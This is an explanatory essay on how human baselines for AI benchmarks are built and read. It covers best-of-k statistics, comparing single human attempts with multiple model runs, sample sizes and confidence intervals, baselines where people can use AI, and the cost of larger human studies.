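When a benchmark has several tasks, evaluators also have to decide whether to use the best person overall or the best attempt on each task. Suppose Ana scores 0.9 on a statistics task and 0.3 on a programming task, while Ben scores 0.4 and 0.8. Each averages 0.6, but taking the better attempt on each task gives an average of 0.85, which neither person achieved. TasteVal's expert baseline uses the best attempt on each task.

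### Why recruiting more people raises the best score

Suppose people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and don't depend on one another. The chance that one person scores at most x is x, so the chance that all k people score at most x is xᵏ. If M is the best of the k scores, its expected value is

$$E[M] = \int_0^1 (1 - x^k)\,dx = 1 - \frac{1}{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

The expected second-best score is (k − 1)/(k + 1), while the expected mean stays at 0.5 however many people take part.

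| People | Expected mean | Expected second best | Expected best | Chance that a model at 0.6 beats everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.6% |

The model in the last column is always better than 60% of people. It will probably beat the human baseline if the evaluator recruits one person, but probably not if the evaluator recruits five and takes the best score.

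Real scores are rarely spread so evenly, and the increase is smaller when they are close together. If everyone scores between 0.8 and 1, going from one person to five raises the expected best only from 0.90 to about 0.97. But however scores are distributed, the best of k randomly chosen people does better, on average, than a share k/(k + 1) of the population, as long as people don't tie.

TasteVal had at least two experts on each task and three on average. If they were drawn at random from a pool of suitable experts, the best of two would be at about the 67th percentile of that pool on average, and the best of four at the 80th. Tasks with more experts would therefore have a stricter human standard. Evaluators who use the best attempt can avoid this by assigning the same number of people to every task, or they can at least publish the number for each one.

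Measuring high percentiles requires a large human comparison group. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) turned a detective board game into a reasoning test and found that over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of its human comparison group to roughly the top 5%. In a group of 20, the top 5% is one person. A study with five people can't distinguish the 84th percentile from the 99th, because a model at either level will often beat all five.

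### One human attempt and several model attempts

Most people in these studies tried each task once, while models often have several runs. Averaging a model's runs is fair, because the average estimates how well it would do on a single attempt and can be compared with the average of several people's single attempts. Comparing a model's best run with an average person favours the model. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best person with an average run, which favours people.

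If a model has the same chance p of passing every task, and its runs are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one pass in } k \text{ runs}) = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all } k \text{ pass}) = p^k$$

On APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable 5 got 9.5% of tasks completely right on a single attempt. If it had a 9.5% chance of success on every task, it would solve 55% of them at least once in eight runs. It actually solved 20.1%, so its successes must come from a small group of tasks that it can often solve, while it cannot solve most of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most consistent model, got only 2.6% of tasks completely right in all eight runs. An "eight-attempt" score could therefore mean 20% or less than 3%, depending on whether a task must be solved once or in every run.

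The best of several runs is useful in practice only if someone can recognise it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) had coding agents build prediction programs, chose the best program using one set of data and scored it on another. Scores were measured in AUC, which shows how well a program ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, and the best of ten by 0.0136. The extra attempts mostly protected against an unusually bad run.

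People's single attempts also include luck. If half of the variance among the five scores in the example came from luck, the person who scored 0.9 would be expected to get about 0.72 on a similar task:

$$0.54 + 0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.54) = 0.72$$

Using 0.9 as the human reference would then overstate how well this person usually does. Evaluators can't estimate the role of luck from one attempt per person. Practice would affect a second attempt at the same task, so evaluators would need to give each person several similar tasks. The effect of luck on a model's score is much easier to measure, because the model can repeat the task with no memory of earlier runs.

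People and agents also need the same rules for failed runs. Benchek and colleagues give a run zero if the model submits nothing or exhausts its budget, but exclude it if an outside fault, such as a provider's outage, stopped it. The same rule for people would give zero to someone who gave up and exclude someone whose computer broke. METR's time estimates exclude both kinds of failed attempt.

### Few people and many questions

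In the example with five people, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.27. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.20 to 0.88, so the model's 0.06 lead over the mean is uninformative. The percentile is just as uncertain. The model beat three of the five people, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 15% to 95% for the share of the population it would beat.

A power calculation estimates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. McCaslin and colleagues, citing the review by Wei and colleagues, recommend choosing the sample size this way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.06 here, a study would need about 160 people, even if the model's score were known exactly. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take only six or seven people by the same formula, or slightly more after a correction for small samples, so small baselines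 can support claims about large gaps.

Published intervals often account only for the choice of questions. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how people and models revise their beliefs, had three human evaluations and more than 2,300 items. Its intervals come from resampling the stories behind the items, and the paper acknowledges that they don't estimate variation across a broader human population. A narrow error bar around the human score could easily lead readers to assume that they do.

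If n people each answer the same m questions, the standard error of their average score is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{people}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{questions}}^2}{m}}$$

Suppose people's true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and they get about 80% of the questions right. With three people and 2,400 questions, the choice of people contributes an error of 5.8 points and the choice of questions contributes 0.8. Doubling the number of questions would barely reduce the total error.

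Even a precise score can be hard to interpret if people disagree about the right answers. *HUME* (2025), a study of text classification and similar tasks, reports a human score of 45.8% for labelling emotions, with a 95% interval from 32.6% to 59.7%. The best model scored 75.4%, but agreement between the people was only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *HUME* suggests that the model may have learned quirks of the answer key, so its lead may not reflect a better understanding of emotions.

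Evaluators sometimes keep recruiting until the results stabilize. *PICon* (2026), which tests how consistently AI models play invented people, recruited human participants in five waves and stopped at 63. Each stability test compared the results for everyone recruited so far with the results for everyone recruited by the previous wave. In the last test, 53 of the 63 people were in both groups, so the averages would have looked similar even if the ten newcomers were quite different. Participants also recruited one another, and most were Korean. Recruiting more people through the same networks would stabilize the average without making it more representative.

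### When people can use AI

A human baseline shows how a model working alone compares with unaided people, or with people using AI if the baseline allowed it.

Suppose the five people in the example can see the model's work and submit it in place of their own. If they always recognise the better version, the three who scored below 0.6 now get 0.6:

| | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
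| Free to submit the model's work | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The model hasn't changed, but it now scores below the human mean and level with the median. Under these rules it could never beat anyone. Real people would sometimes choose the worse version, spoil good work by editing it, or improve on both versions. If a model outperforms people who have access to it, that is therefore evidence that they use it badly, not that it is better than people working alone.

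The *AgentDS* competition let teams use any AI tools. According to the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), it had more than 400 registrations, and 29 teams with 80 members in total submitted valid work over ten days. The researchers later worked out where AI systems working alone would have ranked among those teams. A middling rank means the AI did about as well as a team that may have used similar AI. The ranking excludes the many people who registered but submitted nothing, so the typical ranked team was probably more committed than the typical entrant.

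*K-BrowseComp* (2026) has questions about Korea that require searching the web. Each of 60 sampled questions went to one person, who had up to 30 minutes and couldn't use AI assistants. People found no answer to 44 of the questions, so they got at most 16 right, or 27%. This is a useful measure of how hard the questions are with an ordinary search engine, but it doesn't show how well someone with a current AI assistant would do.

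Human baselines that allow AI tools go out of date as the tools improve, so they need to be reported with the date and the names of the tools. Banning AI gives a more stable standard, though working without it is becoming less common. The ban also has to be enforced, which is easier at a testing centre or with METR's screen recordings than with unsupervised participants at home.

### The cost of larger baselines

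Large human studies can be expensive. One expert attempt at a TasteVal task cost $9,123 on average. Having 160 people attempt each of the eight tasks would cost about $11.7 million, compared with about $220,000 for the 24 attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn paid for. Spreading 160 attempts across the eight tasks would cost about $1.5 million and give a better estimate of the overall average, but each task would have only 20 people.

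The objection is much weaker for short tasks. ARC Prize paid about $13 per attempt before bonuses, so 160 attempts at one game would cost around $2,100. Benchmark designers can also save money on long tasks in several ways.

One way to reduce the effort is to have people attempt only some of the tasks. *MMPB* (2025), which tests whether models can recognise and discuss a particular user's people, pets and objects, has 10,017 questions. Answering them all would have taken too long and tired people out, so its human study used five randomly chosen concepts. Sampling questions can also make a baseline more accurate for the same amount of work, because more people can take part. In the example with three people and 2,400 questions, the three gave 7,200 answers in total. If 36 people all answered the same 200 questions instead, the total would be unchanged but the standard error would fall from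 5.8 points to 3.3.

When people answer only a sample of the questions, the model's score should come from the same sample, in case it is unusually easy or hard. *K-BrowseComp* compared people's answers to 60 questions with GPT-5.5's existing answers to the same questions. The method works less well for TasteVal, which has only eight tasks to sample from.

Expert estimates are cheaper still. METR compared such estimates with timed attempts, and the results support using them for task length, though not necessarily for success rates. When a human study isn't feasible, McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking experts which scores would be worrying. This gives developers a threshold for action, but not an estimate of how people would perform.

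Evaluators can also reuse human results from published studies. Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, had AI agents complete ten psychology experiments in a web browser. On eight of them, they compared the agents' accuracy with that of the original participants, using

$$s = \Phi\left(\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here x is the agent's result, μ and σ are the human mean and standard deviation, and Φ converts the distance from the mean into a percentile on a normal curve. An agent that matches the average participant scores 0.5, and one that does one standard deviation better scores 0.84. This method costs almost nothing, but it supports claims only about the people in the original studies. It also assumes the new version of the experiment is as hard as the old one.

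Researchers who can't afford a large study can make a narrower claim. "The model beat the median of five paid volunteers who had an hour and no AI" is a good result, and a larger study can later test whether it holds for other people. Kang and colleagues similarly suggest labelling a human score as "display-limited" if people couldn't zoom in on small details. Cost can justify a small study, but not poor documentation. The 28 papers in their audit that gave a human score without the number of participants could have added that number for free.
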